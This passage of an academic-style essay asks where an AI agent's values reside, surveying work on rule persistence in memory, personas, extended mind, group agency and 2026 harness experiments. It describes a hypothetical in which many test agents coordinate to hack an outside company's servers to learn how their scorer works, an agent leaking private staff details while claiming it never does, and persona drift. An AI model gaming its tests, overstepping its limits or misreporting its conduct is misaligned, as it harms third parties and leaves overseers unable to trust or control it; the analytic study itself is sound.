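*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, a later paper by Perrier and Bennett, formalizes this problem. It treats an agent's identity as a list of ingredients, such as a name, a role and a constraint, and ties each one to a condition that a programmer can check. A stored ingredient is active only when its condition holds in a way that can affect the model's next output.

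The paper's example is an assistant that focuses on privacy. Suppose a manager once told the purchasing agent never to give suppliers private details about staff, and the agent saved the rule in its memory store. On Tuesday supplier B asks for a phone number for the delivery of the motors. The software searches the store for text that resembles the request and retrieves notes on supplier B and earlier deliveries. One note contains an engineer's private number. The rule about staff details doesn't resemble the request, so it stays inactive in the store, and the agent sends the number. On Wednesday the manager asks whether the agent shares private details with suppliers. This question resembles the rule, so the software retrieves it. The rule is now active, and the agent replies that it never shares such details.

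Better retrieval would not fix every such mismatch. In another of the paper's examples, an agent assures a user that it never stores personal data while its memory software writes whole conversations to disk. The model's statement does not affect what the software does.

The formal definition is slightly looser than the privacy example suggests. If someone defines an ingredient as a condition on the memory store, it counts as active whenever the record exists there, so the privacy rule would count as active on Tuesday. The text view needs the stricter reading, on which a rule is active only if it can affect the model's next output, because a rule that never reaches the model can't explain what the agent does.

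A further problem arises when an agent has several rules. Suppose the purchasing agent also has a spending limit in its memory store, and its software replaces the retrieved text at every step.

| Step | What happens | Spending limit active | Privacy rule active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manager asks about budgets | Yes | No |
| 2 | The manager asks about staff data | No | Yes |
| 3 | The agent places an order and writes to the supplier | Yes | No |

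Both rules are active at some point in these three steps, but never at the same step. The paper calls the first condition occurrence and the second co-instantiation. For a window of steps W and ingredients g₁ to g_k:

- Occurrence: for every ingredient gᵢ there is a step in W at which gᵢ is active.
- Co-instantiation: there is a single step in W at which g₁, g₂, …, g_k are all active.

Co-instantiation implies occurrence, but not the reverse, as the table shows. This is an old result in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. If ◇ means "at some step in the window" and ∧ means "and", then ◇(p ∧ q) implies ◇p ∧ ◇q, but ◇p ∧ ◇q can be true when ◇(p ∧ q) is false.

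The paper turns the two conditions into scores. Weak persistence is the share of windows in which every ingredient occurs at some point, and strong persistence is the share in which they all occur at the same step, so the strong score can never exceed the weak one. If one rule is active only on even steps and another only on odd steps, then with windows of two or more steps the weak score is 1 and the strong score is 0. Someone who asked the agent about each rule in turn would find nothing wrong, yet the agent would fail any task that required both rules at once.

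Even the strong score can be too high for safety rules, because it requires all the rules to be active together at some step, but not necessarily the step at which the agent acts. One remedy is to shorten the window to the step at which the agent acts. The two scores are then identical, and both measure whether every relevant rule is active when the agent places the order.

A larger memory can leave an agent with fewer of its rules in context. If an agent keeps all its rules in one compact block, and its developers add a search function that inserts long passages into the same limited space, the passages may push part of the block out. Keeping retrieved text in the conversation would help the agent in the table, but only until the software shortens the conversation to save space. The paper recommends fixing a block of rules permanently in the context, or having the software refuse to act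 until the required rules are active.

These theorems are about a simplified model, and Perrier and Bennett leave measurements on real agents to future work. Even a rule that is in the context can have little effect, because how well models use a passage in a long context depends on where the passage appears.

If the agent's values are its active sentences, it valued privacy on Wednesday and not on Tuesday. Defenders will find that odd, since people don't stop valuing privacy while they think about something else. They can say instead that the agent has a standing value as long as the rule becomes active whenever it is relevant. For the purchasing agent, that depends on how the software searches the memory store and how the supplier words a request. So even with the model held fixed, whether the agent values privacy depends on the orchestration code that selects the stored sentences as well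 as on the sentences themselves.

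## Conversations, characters and whole systems as holders of values

An agent ranks caution over speed only while its weights, stored text and orchestration code work together. The holder of that value may therefore be something that comes into being when they run, such as a single conversation, a character, or the whole agent over months of use. Philosophers have debated the closely related question of what a person is talking to when she talks to an AI system. Most of them ask about minds, beliefs and desires, but the candidates they propose are also plausible holders of values, because a holder of values has to act, last for some time and have priorities that fit together.

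### Instances, threads and personas

Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent about motors on Monday and continues the same conversation on Tuesday. Philosophers have proposed four things, besides the model, that she might be dealing with on both days.

- A physical instance is the particular hardware that runs the model over some period.
- A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
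- A thread is a series of instances, each of which takes over the record of the conversation from the one before it.
- A persona is a stable character, with recognisable traits and values, that the model adopts.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to threads, and that these are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as believing it, whether or not it has real beliefs. This standard is deliberately low, and Chalmers grants that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map meets it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would meet it too, so we learn little from the terms about what is special in a language model. The low standard is not a problem in the purchasing case,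 where the managers want to know which priorities their agent acts on and can leave the nature of its mind open.

Beckmann and Butlin list five requirements that Chalmers sets for an interlocutor. It must itself process what the user writes and produce the replies (interactivity). It must last through the conversation (persistence). Its apparent beliefs and desires must fit together (coherence), and they must be the ones our theory ascribes to it (faithfulness). It must also be a single system (unity).

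A physical instance may not last through a conversation, because the conversation may pass between servers. A virtual instance survives the move, since it is the same model in the same conversation. But some providers also switch models during a conversation, sending easy messages to a quick model and hard ones to a model that reasons at length. Each switch ends one virtual instance and starts another. Chalmers prefers threads because they continue through the switch. He defines a thread as a chain of instances, each the successor of the one before. An instance I′ is the successor of an instance I if I′ receives the conversation history of I, including its latest input and output, as its context.

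If a quick model orders at once and a reasoning model asks for references, a thread that alternates between them may have no stable ranking of speed and caution. Congdon notes that a program could in principle switch between two companies' models at every token, and he expects, without having tried it, that the text would still read coherently. Since no single model would then produce the thread, he suggests that threads exist, if at all, only at the level of one token, the context before it and the weights that produced it. He also cites mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different sub-networks. Beckmann and Butlin point out that all tokens in such models share the layers that carry information from earlier text to later text, so a common system still connects them.

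Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's test, as Beckmann and Butlin report it, is to look for entities whose behaviour we can predict well from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note that ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to language models is appealing partly because we already explain people and animals this way. The model as a whole fails the test because it behaves too differently across contexts. Single conversations do better, and Goldstein and Lederman predict them by assuming that an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and also pursues the goals in its prompt.

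On this test, a purchasing conversation in March is easy to predict if we assume it puts caution first, and one in June if we assume it puts speed first. The two conversations would then be separate holders of different values, and neither would have changed. The managers' remark that the agent "has come to favour" speed would be true of the series of conversations, just as a firm's customers can become younger as a group although no individual customer does.

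### Birch's objection and the reply from attention

According to Jonathan Birch, nothing lasts through a conversation with a chatbot. Each step is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre, and only the transcript links one step to the next. He calls users' feeling that a companion is present throughout the persisting interlocutor illusion. He compares the situation to a clinic where patients see a different doctor each time, and detailed notes from one doctor don't make the next one the same person.

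*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that the comparison with doctors who share notes leaves out the weights. A new doctor brings her own brain and history to the notes. To resemble a language model, the clinic would have to give each successor exactly the same brain and a record of everything the previous doctor had ever perceived. The essay also borrows an argument from Chalmers that Amazon's shopping cart runs on many machines around the world, but people don't conclude from this that the cart doesn't exist.

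Beckmann and Butlin's reply concerns what happens inside the network. For every token the model processes, each of its attention heads, the components that look back at earlier text, stores two vectors. One is a key, which works like an index entry, and the other holds the content. When the model processes a later token, the head forms a query and compares it with all the stored keys. In simplified form:

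r = Σⱼ αⱼ uⱼ, with αⱼ ∝ exp(q · kⱼ)

Here q is the query, kⱼ and uⱼ are the key and the content stored for earlier token j, αⱼ is the share of attention that token j gets, and ∝ means "in proportion to". The model then uses the result r in predicting the next token. By Beckmann and Butlin's count, when Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it uses 64,000 of these links, each carrying a list of 128 numbers.

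Some of the information that passes along the links resembles a plan. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" was active before Claude began the line. Attention then carried this representation forward and steered the wording towards "rabbit". A purchasing agent might likewise settle on a supplier a few sentences before naming it.

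This supports the virtual instance over the thread. A different model can't use the stored vectors, because they only make sense with the weights that produced them. It has to compute its own from the transcript, and it might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that when a conversation switches models, it involves successive minds.

Despite this reply, Birch is roughly right about what the system transfers when a conversation moves to another server with the same model. The new server usually rebuilds the vectors from the transcript, and the results are almost identical. The transcript and the weights therefore fix nearly everything that attention passes on, so together they preserve much more than Birch allows.

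The dispute matters less for values than for consciousness. A series of doctors with the same training and notes could treat patients with steady priorities even if no single doctor was there throughout. Whether the purchasing agent's priorities survive a change of model depends on how the new model ranks the same considerations, and the firm can test that by giving both models the same cases where those considerations conflict.

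### Personas as bearers

The character a model plays can change partway through a conversation, as when Llama drifted from helpful assistant to dangerous companion in the experiment by Lu and colleagues. Beckmann and Butlin offer two views on which such a change is also a change from one mind to another. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance that falls within one persona, so a conversation that drifts from assistant to companion contains two minds in succession. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce behaviour whenever a given persona is active. All assistant behaviour, in any conversation on that model, then belongs to a single mind.

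The example given for the model-persona view is a character called Aura, who claims to be conscious and appears to some users after long conversations. Suppose a user loses her account, starts again with the same model and talks it back into being Aura. It seems natural to say that she has, to some extent, recovered the Aura she knew. But the two Auras share no memories, and two simultaneous conversations could give Aura contradictory beliefs.

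The strongest reason to treat personas as holders of values is evidence that a model's preferences change with its persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Gilg and co-workers, who found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model likes a task. With the default assistant, this direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a fraudulent e-mail, but with an "evil" persona it was strongly active for the e-mail. The direction seems to represent the preferences of whichever persona is active, as we would expect if personas have values.

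Personas also seem to persist through attention. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a long conversation in which it had become Aura, then altered only the stored vectors for its own earlier replies, shifting them by about 15% towards the assistant. When asked who it was, the unaltered model called itself a ghost in the machine all ten times, while the altered model called itself a language model all ten times. On twelve further questions, the alteration lowered the model's average score from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 (assistant) to 9 (Aura). The experiment used one model and one conversation, and they call their results preliminary.

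Both views face problems. The instance-persona view implies that after a change of persona, a mind begins its existence with someone else's memories, because the new persona has access to everything the old one said and stored. By contrast, people usually say that Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain, was the same man before and after. The model-persona view requires personas to have real boundaries, so that a model settles into one or another. Some evidence suggests that the assistant, the evil persona and Aura have such boundaries. If personas blend into one another instead, there is no principled way to count them.

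Playing a role may be shallower than having a persona. When models play Charles Darwin, their representations of what is true stay largely intact. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model drawn deeply into the part may comply. The careful buyer in the purchasing agent's character file is probably a role on top of the assistant persona. If so, the agent could stop acting like a careful buyer between March and June while keeping its persona and the broad values that come with it.

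### Characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, locate the character in the exchange between the user and the system, where each side forms a picture of the other, acts on it and corrects it. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a full listing. Ascribing beliefs and desires to a character is an efficient way to predict a conversation, whereas a prediction from the underlying computations would be impractically long. On Dennett's view of the mind, that is enough for the character to have beliefs and desires.

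This idea can be applied to an order log. If the log records 200 decisions, each as "asked for references" or "did not", listing them takes 200 bits. The rule "ask for references from every new supplier" might take 40 bits to write down and fail 5 times. Stating the number of exceptions takes about 8 bits, and identifying them takes about 31, because there are roughly 2.5 billion ways to choose 5 decisions out of 200. The total is about 80 bits, well under 200, so the rule describes a real pattern. If the rule failed 100 times, identifying the exceptions alone would take about 196 bits, and the full description would be longer than the plain list. Caution would then be a poor description of the agent, even if its character file described it as cautious.

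Keeling and Street test the idea on cases where it might attribute minds too widely. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man named Chuck befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. His beliefs about Wilson's moods predict nothing, and a second castaway guessing those moods independently would have no reason to agree with him. By contrast, two users who disagree about whether an AI character will refuse a request can check by making the request. In the game Dungeons & Dragons, two players might voice a queen and a bard. The characters' desires help predict what happens, but the players' desires predict it just as well and also cover the moments when someone steps out of the game. We should therefore count only the players' two minds, because counting the characters as minds doesn't improve our predictions.

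Keeling and Street argue that the same reasoning does not make the model the player and the character a mere part, because the model has no comparable psychology behind the character. They cite evidence that trained assistants behave much like base models outside the dialogue format. Their argument depends on Dennett's view of the mind, and they claim only that their view is plausible. They also concede that a minimal instruction such as "You are a pirate" may produce nothing that needs a psychological explanation.

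Keeling and Street think that a character can survive a change of model. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a feared pirate whom several men play in turn. Later states of the character must depend on earlier ones in the right way. For example, it might apologise more readily after a user has scolded it. A new model can continue the character if it can represent the character's psychology and act accordingly. The character can survive gradual drift, as a person does, but a prompt that transforms it all at once may replace it with another character.

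Here is how the candidates fare in the two situations that matter most for an agent.

| Bearer | The provider sends the conversation to another model | One memory store serves many sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical instance | New bearer, as after any change of hardware | Sessions on the same hardware share a bearer, with or without common notes |
| Virtual instance | New bearer | One bearer per session, each reading the same notes |
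| Thread | Same bearer | One bearer per session, or a branching one if shared notes count as a shared record |
| Instance-persona | New bearer | At least one bearer per session |
| Model-persona | New bearer, since the mechanisms belong to the model | One bearer for all sessions in the same persona, even without the notes |
| Character as a real pattern | Same bearer if the new model can keep up the character | Possibly one bearer, if the notes carry its priorities from session to session |

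The shared memory store makes threads especially hard to count. In Chalmers's successor relation, one instance passes a whole conversation to the next. If the purchasing agent runs forty sessions at once, each may write notes that the other thirty-nine read an hour later. Every session then has many partial predecessors, and the definition does not determine whether there is one thread or forty.

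Yet the notes about pleased employees influenced the June orders through this kind of sharing. Most of the candidates don't last long enough to account for that influence, and the model-persona would exist without the notes. The managers were talking about something that lasted from March to June and kept its notes.

### The whole agent as an extended mind

The clerk with the notebook resembles the best-known example in the literature on where the mind ends. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. Inga, who is healthy, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

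They rely on what philosophers now call the parity principle. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it went on inside the head, then it is part of the person's thinking. To exclude encyclopaedias and passing remarks, they name features that make the notebook count:

1. Otto relies on it constantly and seldom acts on such matters without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information easily.
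3. He accepts what he finds without further checking.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers doubted whether past endorsement is necessary, since people can acquire beliefs without noticing. In an agent, the nearest equivalent of past endorsement is the agent's own decision to write the text down. Here is how the parts of the purchasing agent's harness compare with the four features.

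| Part | Relied on constantly | Easy to reach | Accepted without checking | Endorsed by the agent earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes, at every step | Yes | Mostly | No, the firm wrote it |
| Character file | Yes, except by helpers that do not receive it | Yes | Mostly | Only if the agent can edit it |
| Memory store | Only when the search finds the right note | Depends on the search | Mostly | Often, since the agent wrote most of it |
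| Tools, such as the supplier database | Only for some tasks | Yes, while the service works | Often | No, outsiders supply the content |
| Orchestration code | The model does not consult it | Does not apply | Does not apply | No |

The system prompt and the character file have the best case for counting as part of the agent if we drop the requirement of past endorsement, and the memory store has the best case if we keep it. The supplier database is closer to a telephone directory than to Otto's notebook, because its contents reveal little about the agent that uses it. If a vendor corrects a supplier's address, we would say that the agent has better information, not that its priorities have changed. Outsiders can still influence those priorities through a tool, for instance if the database begins to rank suppliers by delivery speed and the agent always picks the top one.

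Orchestration code has to be judged by the parity principle itself, since nobody consults it as one consults a notebook. The part that searches the notes and decides which of them the model receives does what we would call remembering or paying attention in a person, so by parity it belongs to the agent. The part that blocks orders above €10,000 is more like a locked safe in the firm's office. It enforces the firm's thrift, and an agent that keeps trying to place a €50,000 order doesn't become thrifty by being blocked.

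In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008), Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that a causal connection to a thinking process, however close, doesn't make something part of that process. For example, the metal strip in a thermostat expands as the room warms, but that expansion takes place in the strip, not throughout the room. They add that thinking involves representations whose meaning doesn't depend on convention, whereas the meaning of the words in Otto's notebook does.

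Their objection has some force against the idea that the notes are part of the model, since the employees' requests also affect every order and nobody would count the employees as parts of the agent. It has less force against the idea that the composite holds the values, because the model makes no choices without a context and so isn't a complete thinker with a notebook attached. The point about conventional meaning might also count against the weights, which were trained on text that people wrote, and philosophers dispute whether a model's internal representations have meaning of their own.

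The objection does mean that anyone who ascribes values to the whole agent has to show that its parts work together as one system with priorities of its own. Showing that each part influences what the agent does is not enough.

### Group agency

In *Group Agency* (2011), a book about organisations such as companies, courts and parties, Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for a group to be an agent. They define an agent as a system with states that represent how things are, states that motivate it towards how things should be, and the capacity to act on the two together. On their account, a group is an agent if its organisation gives the group as a whole such states and keeps them reasonably consistent.

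That last requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose three managers vote on a new supplier and agree to use it only if the price is fair and the references are sound.

| | The price is fair | The references are sound | Use the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but the majority accepts both criteria and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, on questions linked in this way, no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can guarantee consistent and complete group judgments if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, treats all members alike and treats all questions alike. A group that wants to be consistent must give up one of these requirements. It might vote only on the two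 criteria and accept the conclusion that follows, even though most members reject it. List and Pettit infer that a group's attitude on each question can't simply be the majority attitude of its members.

The parts of a purchasing agent are not members in this sense, since a character file, for example, has no opinions and cannot vote. But the agent as a whole fits the conditions fairly well. Its notes and current context represent suppliers and orders. Its training, prompt and character file motivate it, and it acts on these by placing orders through a loop of model calls and tool calls. No single part meets all the conditions. The average rate of caution also belongs to the whole agent, since it depends on the weights and the harness together.

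Many agents are weak on consistency. In June the page about the careful buyer conflicts with the notes about same-day orders, and nothing in the harness compares them, so each of forty sessions may settle the conflict differently. In a firm, a purchasing manager would notice the contradiction and decide. An agent whose software regularly checks its notes against its character file, or passes such conflicts to a human, is a better candidate for having values as a whole than one that merely accumulates text. Whether the whole system holds values may therefore have no general answer, and may depend on how well the developers have integrated a particular agent.

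Composites can also overlap. If the firm's invoicing agent reads the purchasing agent's notes, the two agents share a carrier of values, and one batch of remarks about impatient employees can change the priorities of both. They can still be separate bearers of values, just as two departments can work from one handbook, but the firm can't work out how many files to inspect by counting bearers.

### A crowd of agents

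Group agency is more than an analogy when many AI agents act together. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 agents for skill at cyberattacks, intending them to work in isolation. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and 600 of them break into an outside company's servers. Their messages suggest that most of them wanted to learn how the test's scoring software works and few cared about stealing the answers.

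That aim might belong to the model, since training on scored tasks could leave a lasting interest in how scoring works, and such an interest would appear in many agents at once. But 400 of the 1,000 agents did not join. If all of them ran on identical weights, the difference between joining and staying out must come from what each agent had in its context, or from chance.

Each agent could also have this aim alone, since every agent has a test to pass and knowing how the scorer works would help. The value here is the priority that 600 agents gave to learning about the scorer over staying within the limits of the test. The messages could have spread the idea from agent to agent, much as notes spread a preference for speed across the purchasing agent's sessions.

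Cooperation alone isn't enough to ascribe the aim to the group. List and Pettit distinguish joint action, in which individuals pursue a shared goal together, from a group agent, which forms and maintains attitudes of its own. People who push a stalled car together act jointly without creating a new agent. Keeling and Street's point about the game also applies here. If the individual agents' aims predict the attack just as well, positing a group mind adds nothing. The messages are evidence of coordination, but we can explain the motive without an aim that no single agent has.

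It would be reasonable to ascribe the aim to the group if the agents had also divided up the work, overruled members who wanted to stop, and kept to the plan as some agents finished and others replaced them. The plan would then have outlasted its individual supporters. If isolated copies of the same agents had targeted the scorer without exchanging any messages, the aim would belong to each agent and would most likely reside in the weights or instructions they all shared.

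## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change what surrounds it

The purchasing firm could test some of these claims by moving the same model into different agent software, giving the old and new versions of the agent the same orders, and checking whether they rank caution and speed the same way. The weights would be the same in both, so any systematic difference would come from the software. Researchers ran several experiments of this kind in 2026, measuring values, answers to safety questions and compliance with a bank's rules. At first sight, their results disagree about how much the software matters.

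### Scoring values from an agent's actions

Dong and colleagues' test, Agent-ValueBench, contains 4,335 tasks for agents, set in 394 simulated environments, which are small programs with their own data and tools. The values it tests come from 28 psychological inventories with 332 dimensions in all. Each task puts two values in conflict, but the instructions for writing the tasks forbid naming either value or hinting at a dilemma, so each task reads like an ordinary work order.

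For every task a language model drafted two sample solutions, one typical of each value, and psychologists checked them. The steps of each solution then supplied the items of a checklist, with weights from 1 to 5. An agent's adherence to a value on one task is

A = 10 · Σ wᵢyᵢ / (2 · Σ wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of item i and yᵢ is the agent's score on it (0, 1 or 2). Suppose the checklist for caution has two items, asking for references (weight 3) and comparing the price with earlier orders (weight 1). An agent that fully does the first and skips the second scores 10 × (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (2 × 4) = 7.5. If its score for speed is 5, the task counts as a win for caution in the Bradley–Terry ranking.

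The scoring seems fairly reliable. Psychologists judged 240 unlabelled sample solutions, and their majority vote matched the intended value in 228. In another check, three psychologists scored 100 runs by hand to determine which value the agent favoured, or whether neither was clearly ahead. The scores from the language model normally used gave the same result in 92 of those runs. When the researchers repeated runs, the standard deviation of the adherence scores averaged 0.31 points.

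Dong and colleagues first ran 14 models in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The models behaved similarly. On an inventory of five moral values, 11 of the 14 put care or loyalty first. On an inventory of 14 everyday values, privacy came last or second to last for 13 of them. Similar training may have given the models similar priorities, or the tasks may make some values easier to act on than others. Some scores still differed sharply, such as those for respect for authority, where Grok 4.20 scored 7.80 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 2.09.

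### One model in several products

The researchers then moved three of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, from the plain loop into commercial or open-source agent software: Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. They did not test every model in every product. They scored each model on 31 values, giving 93 model-value pairs. In 74% of these pairs, the highest and lowest scores across harnesses differed by more than one point, and in 26% by more than two. If the harness had no effect, variation between repeated runs would typically produce a gap of about half a point. Rankings also changed, with authority moving from last of the five moral values for Sonnet in the plain loop to second in Claude Code.

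Dong and colleagues describe these shifts as comparable to the differences between model families, which they put at 0.33 to 1.25 points. However, those figures compare averages over all the values in an inventory, which smooths out differences, while the harness figures concern one value at a time. Models can differ by far more on a single value, and Grok and Gemini are 5.7 points apart on authority. The results support the more modest claim that changing the harness can noticeably change how strongly an agent acts on a particular value.

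The direction of the change also depended on the model. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 but raised Kimi's from 4.18 to 7.67. We can express this by splitting each score into parts:

S(m, h) = a + b(m) + c(h) + d(m, h)

Here a is the overall average, b(m) is what model m adds in every harness, c(h) is what harness h adds to every model, and d(m, h) is the remainder for that combination, which statisticians call the interaction. If d were always zero, Codex would shift every model by the same amount, but it shifted these two models in opposite directions.

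Several of these scores are identical to two decimals for different models, which suggests that each score is based on few tasks. On preference for predictability, for example, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 both score 8.13 in the plain loop, and Kimi scores 8.13 in OpenClaw. On the inventory of ten basic values, the ranks run up to 29 in the plain loop but only to 10 in the other harnesses, so they aren't directly comparable. The products also differ in their prompts, tools and code all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these caused a shift.

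### The same instructions as a prompt and as a skill

Dong and colleagues also tried to change the agents' priorities deliberately. For each model they wrote a skill, a package of instructions and examples that agent software makes available to the model. Each skill ranked the five moral values in an order chosen to differ as much as possible from the model's own. The skill for GPT-5.4 put care first and fairness last, defined every value and worked through sample conflicts. For comparison, they merged the same material into a single prompt.

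By their count, skills put an average of 3.7 of the five values in exactly the intended place, compared with 1.3 for prompts. That comparison favours skills, because it uses the best harness for each model with a skill but only the plain loop with a prompt. For the seven combinations of model and product that have both versions in the published rankings, skills placed an average of 2.7 values correctly and prompts placed 1.0. A random order would also average one, so by this measure the prompts did no better than chance, although they did move individual values. The skills did better, but not reliably. With a skill, GPT-5.4 followed the intended order exactly in Codex but placed only one value correctly in OpenClaw.

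This is a problem for the view that an agent's values are in its text, because the wording was nearly the same in both versions but its effect depended on how the software delivered it.

A result that the main discussion of steering leaves out gives some support to the weights view. The researchers repeated the experiment with the inventory of ten values, and for Sonnet and Kimi they wrote rankings that put security last. With a skill in place, security still ranked in the top three in all five combinations of these models and products. Dong and colleagues conclude that the best means of aligning agents is shifting from the model to the harness and its skills. Their results on the five moral values fit that conclusion, but the ten-value results suggest that some priorities survive detailed contrary instructions. Those priorities could come from training, or the tasks could leave little room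 to put security last.

### Chat answers, actions and a theorem

The same researchers compared four models as chatbots and as agents. For the chat version, they described each task and its environment in one prompt and offered the two kinds of behaviour as multiple-choice answers. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked authority first among the moral values in chat and last as an agent. On an inventory that measures the wish for definite answers, all four models ranked order and structure first in chat, but only DeepSeek did as an agent.

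The two versions of the test gave different rankings. A model may well choose differently when it has to act, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from acting, because the versions also differed in other ways. The chat version made the conflict visible by showing the model both options, while the agent version kept it hidden. A program could also read the chat answers directly, whereas a language model had to judge the agent's recorded steps.

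Dong and colleagues add a theorem which they present as theoretical support for the claim that an agent's values differ from its model's. It concerns two ways of running a model, as a chatbot (L) and as an agent (A). Let μ be the distribution of the model's raw output. Each way of running the model turns that output into a distribution of observable evidence, such as whether it asks for references. Call these distributions ν_L and ν_A. The value profile V is the list of average scores that all possible scoring rules f would give:

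V_L = (∫ f dν_L for every f) and V_A = (∫ f dν_A for every f)

The rules only have to be bounded, meaning their scores stay within finite limits. By the theorem, V_L = V_A exactly when ν_L = ν_A.

One direction of the proof holds because identical distributions give identical averages. For the other, we can score any event, such as the agent asking for references, as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is then the probability of the event. If all averages agree, so do the probabilities of all events, and the two distributions are the same. Another part of the theorem is that the profiles agree for every possible μ only if the two ways of running the model treat every output alike.

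This argument proves very little about agents. It defines values as the distribution of outcomes, so it follows from the definition that two ways of running a model have the same values only if they yield the same outcomes equally often. Experiments are still needed to show whether chatbots and agents actually differ. The definition is also extremely strict. If the purchasing agent asked for references in 75.0% of cases with one version of its software and 75.1% with the next, its values would have changed. A defender of the weights view could reject the definition, since on the conditional reading the values are the same in both cases.

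### Sixty thousand answers to safety questions

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, examined both the harness and the format of the test. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered 2,617 questions on social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (here, agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed) and the refusal of harmful but not harmless requests. Each model answered every question in four ways:

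- Directly, in a single call.
- In a ReAct loop with a few simple tools.
- With a critic, which was the same model under a different prompt. It reviewed the answer, and the model could then revise it once.
- By map-reduce, in which the model splits a question into parts, works on each part in a separate call and combines the results.

Gringras registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

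On average, the harness had little effect. The ReAct loop and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating conditions as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. The type of harness explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

Even if the harness explains only half a percent of the variance in answers, it can cause a drop in safety that would matter to anyone running the system. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so single answers vary a great deal whatever the harness. If about three answers in four are safe, the variance of a single answer is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Four conditions with drops of 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 7.3 points have a variance of about 0.0009, which is roughly 0.5% of that. Benchmarks explain a larger share mostly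 because some questions are much harder than others. On the sycophancy questions, for example, only 33.8% of direct answers resisted the user's opinion.

The sycophancy questions also showed the largest difference between models. Under map-reduce, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell by 16.8 points for Opus and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

Gringras traced much of what happened under map-reduce to an artefact of the answer format. In a typical sycophancy question, a user expresses a strong opinion and asks the model to pick one of several answers. When the model split such a question into parts, it often left out the answer options. In a check of 150 cases, the options appeared in 75 inputs to the splitting step, but in at most five inputs at any position among the later calls. The harness therefore gave those calls an open question, and the last call, which did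 see the options, had to turn free text into a choice.

A further experiment with 4,400 answers from five models measured the effect of question format without map-reduce. When Gringras removed the answer options, the share of safe answers rose by 19.6 points on sycophancy and 4.8 on bias, while the score on a general knowledge test fell by 9.2. Within each format, a harness that gave the whole question to three separate calls and combined their answers made almost no difference. With options, 772 of 1,100 answers were correct or safe both with and without that harness. Without options, 837 were correct or safe with the harness and 843 without it.

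The format gaps may not reflect any change in the models' behaviour. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so part of each gap could come from the scoring. Gringras therefore describes the gaps as differences in measurement. This further experiment also used a different harness from the original map-reduce, so it doesn't prove that the missing options account for the whole 7.3-point drop. In the main study too, identifying refusals by keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

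The study is also less relevant to agents than its harnesses suggest. The ReAct loop offered a calculator, a text search over the question and a scratchpad, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs. Sycophantic answers did not lose anyone money or send any orders. Gringras also used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main tool to build the test software, although the drop under map-reduce remained when the analysis excluded Opus.

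### A simulated bank

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tests agents on more realistic actions in a simulated retail bank, with tools for making refunds, processing withdrawals and blocking cards. A manual of forty sections tells the agent what it may do. Many of its rules paraphrase European law, such as the 14-day right to withdraw from a consumer credit agreement. The tools always work, even when the manual forbids the action. Four open-weight models each handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 episodes.

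In the pipeline, the bank's software looks up everything relevant beforehand, and the model returns a list of actions and a message to the customer. In the tool loop, the model has the whole manual and takes one step at a time. The other three harnesses each change one thing about the loop. One replaces the manual with a search function, one adds eighty harmless entries of customer history, and one sends every message and every action that would change something to a reviewer. The reviewer, a separate call to the same model, can block what the agent proposes.

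A program scored each episode from the recorded actions and messages. It counted violations, where the agent did something forbidden, separately from over-refusals, where the agent failed to do something required. The percentages below are the share of episodes with neither.

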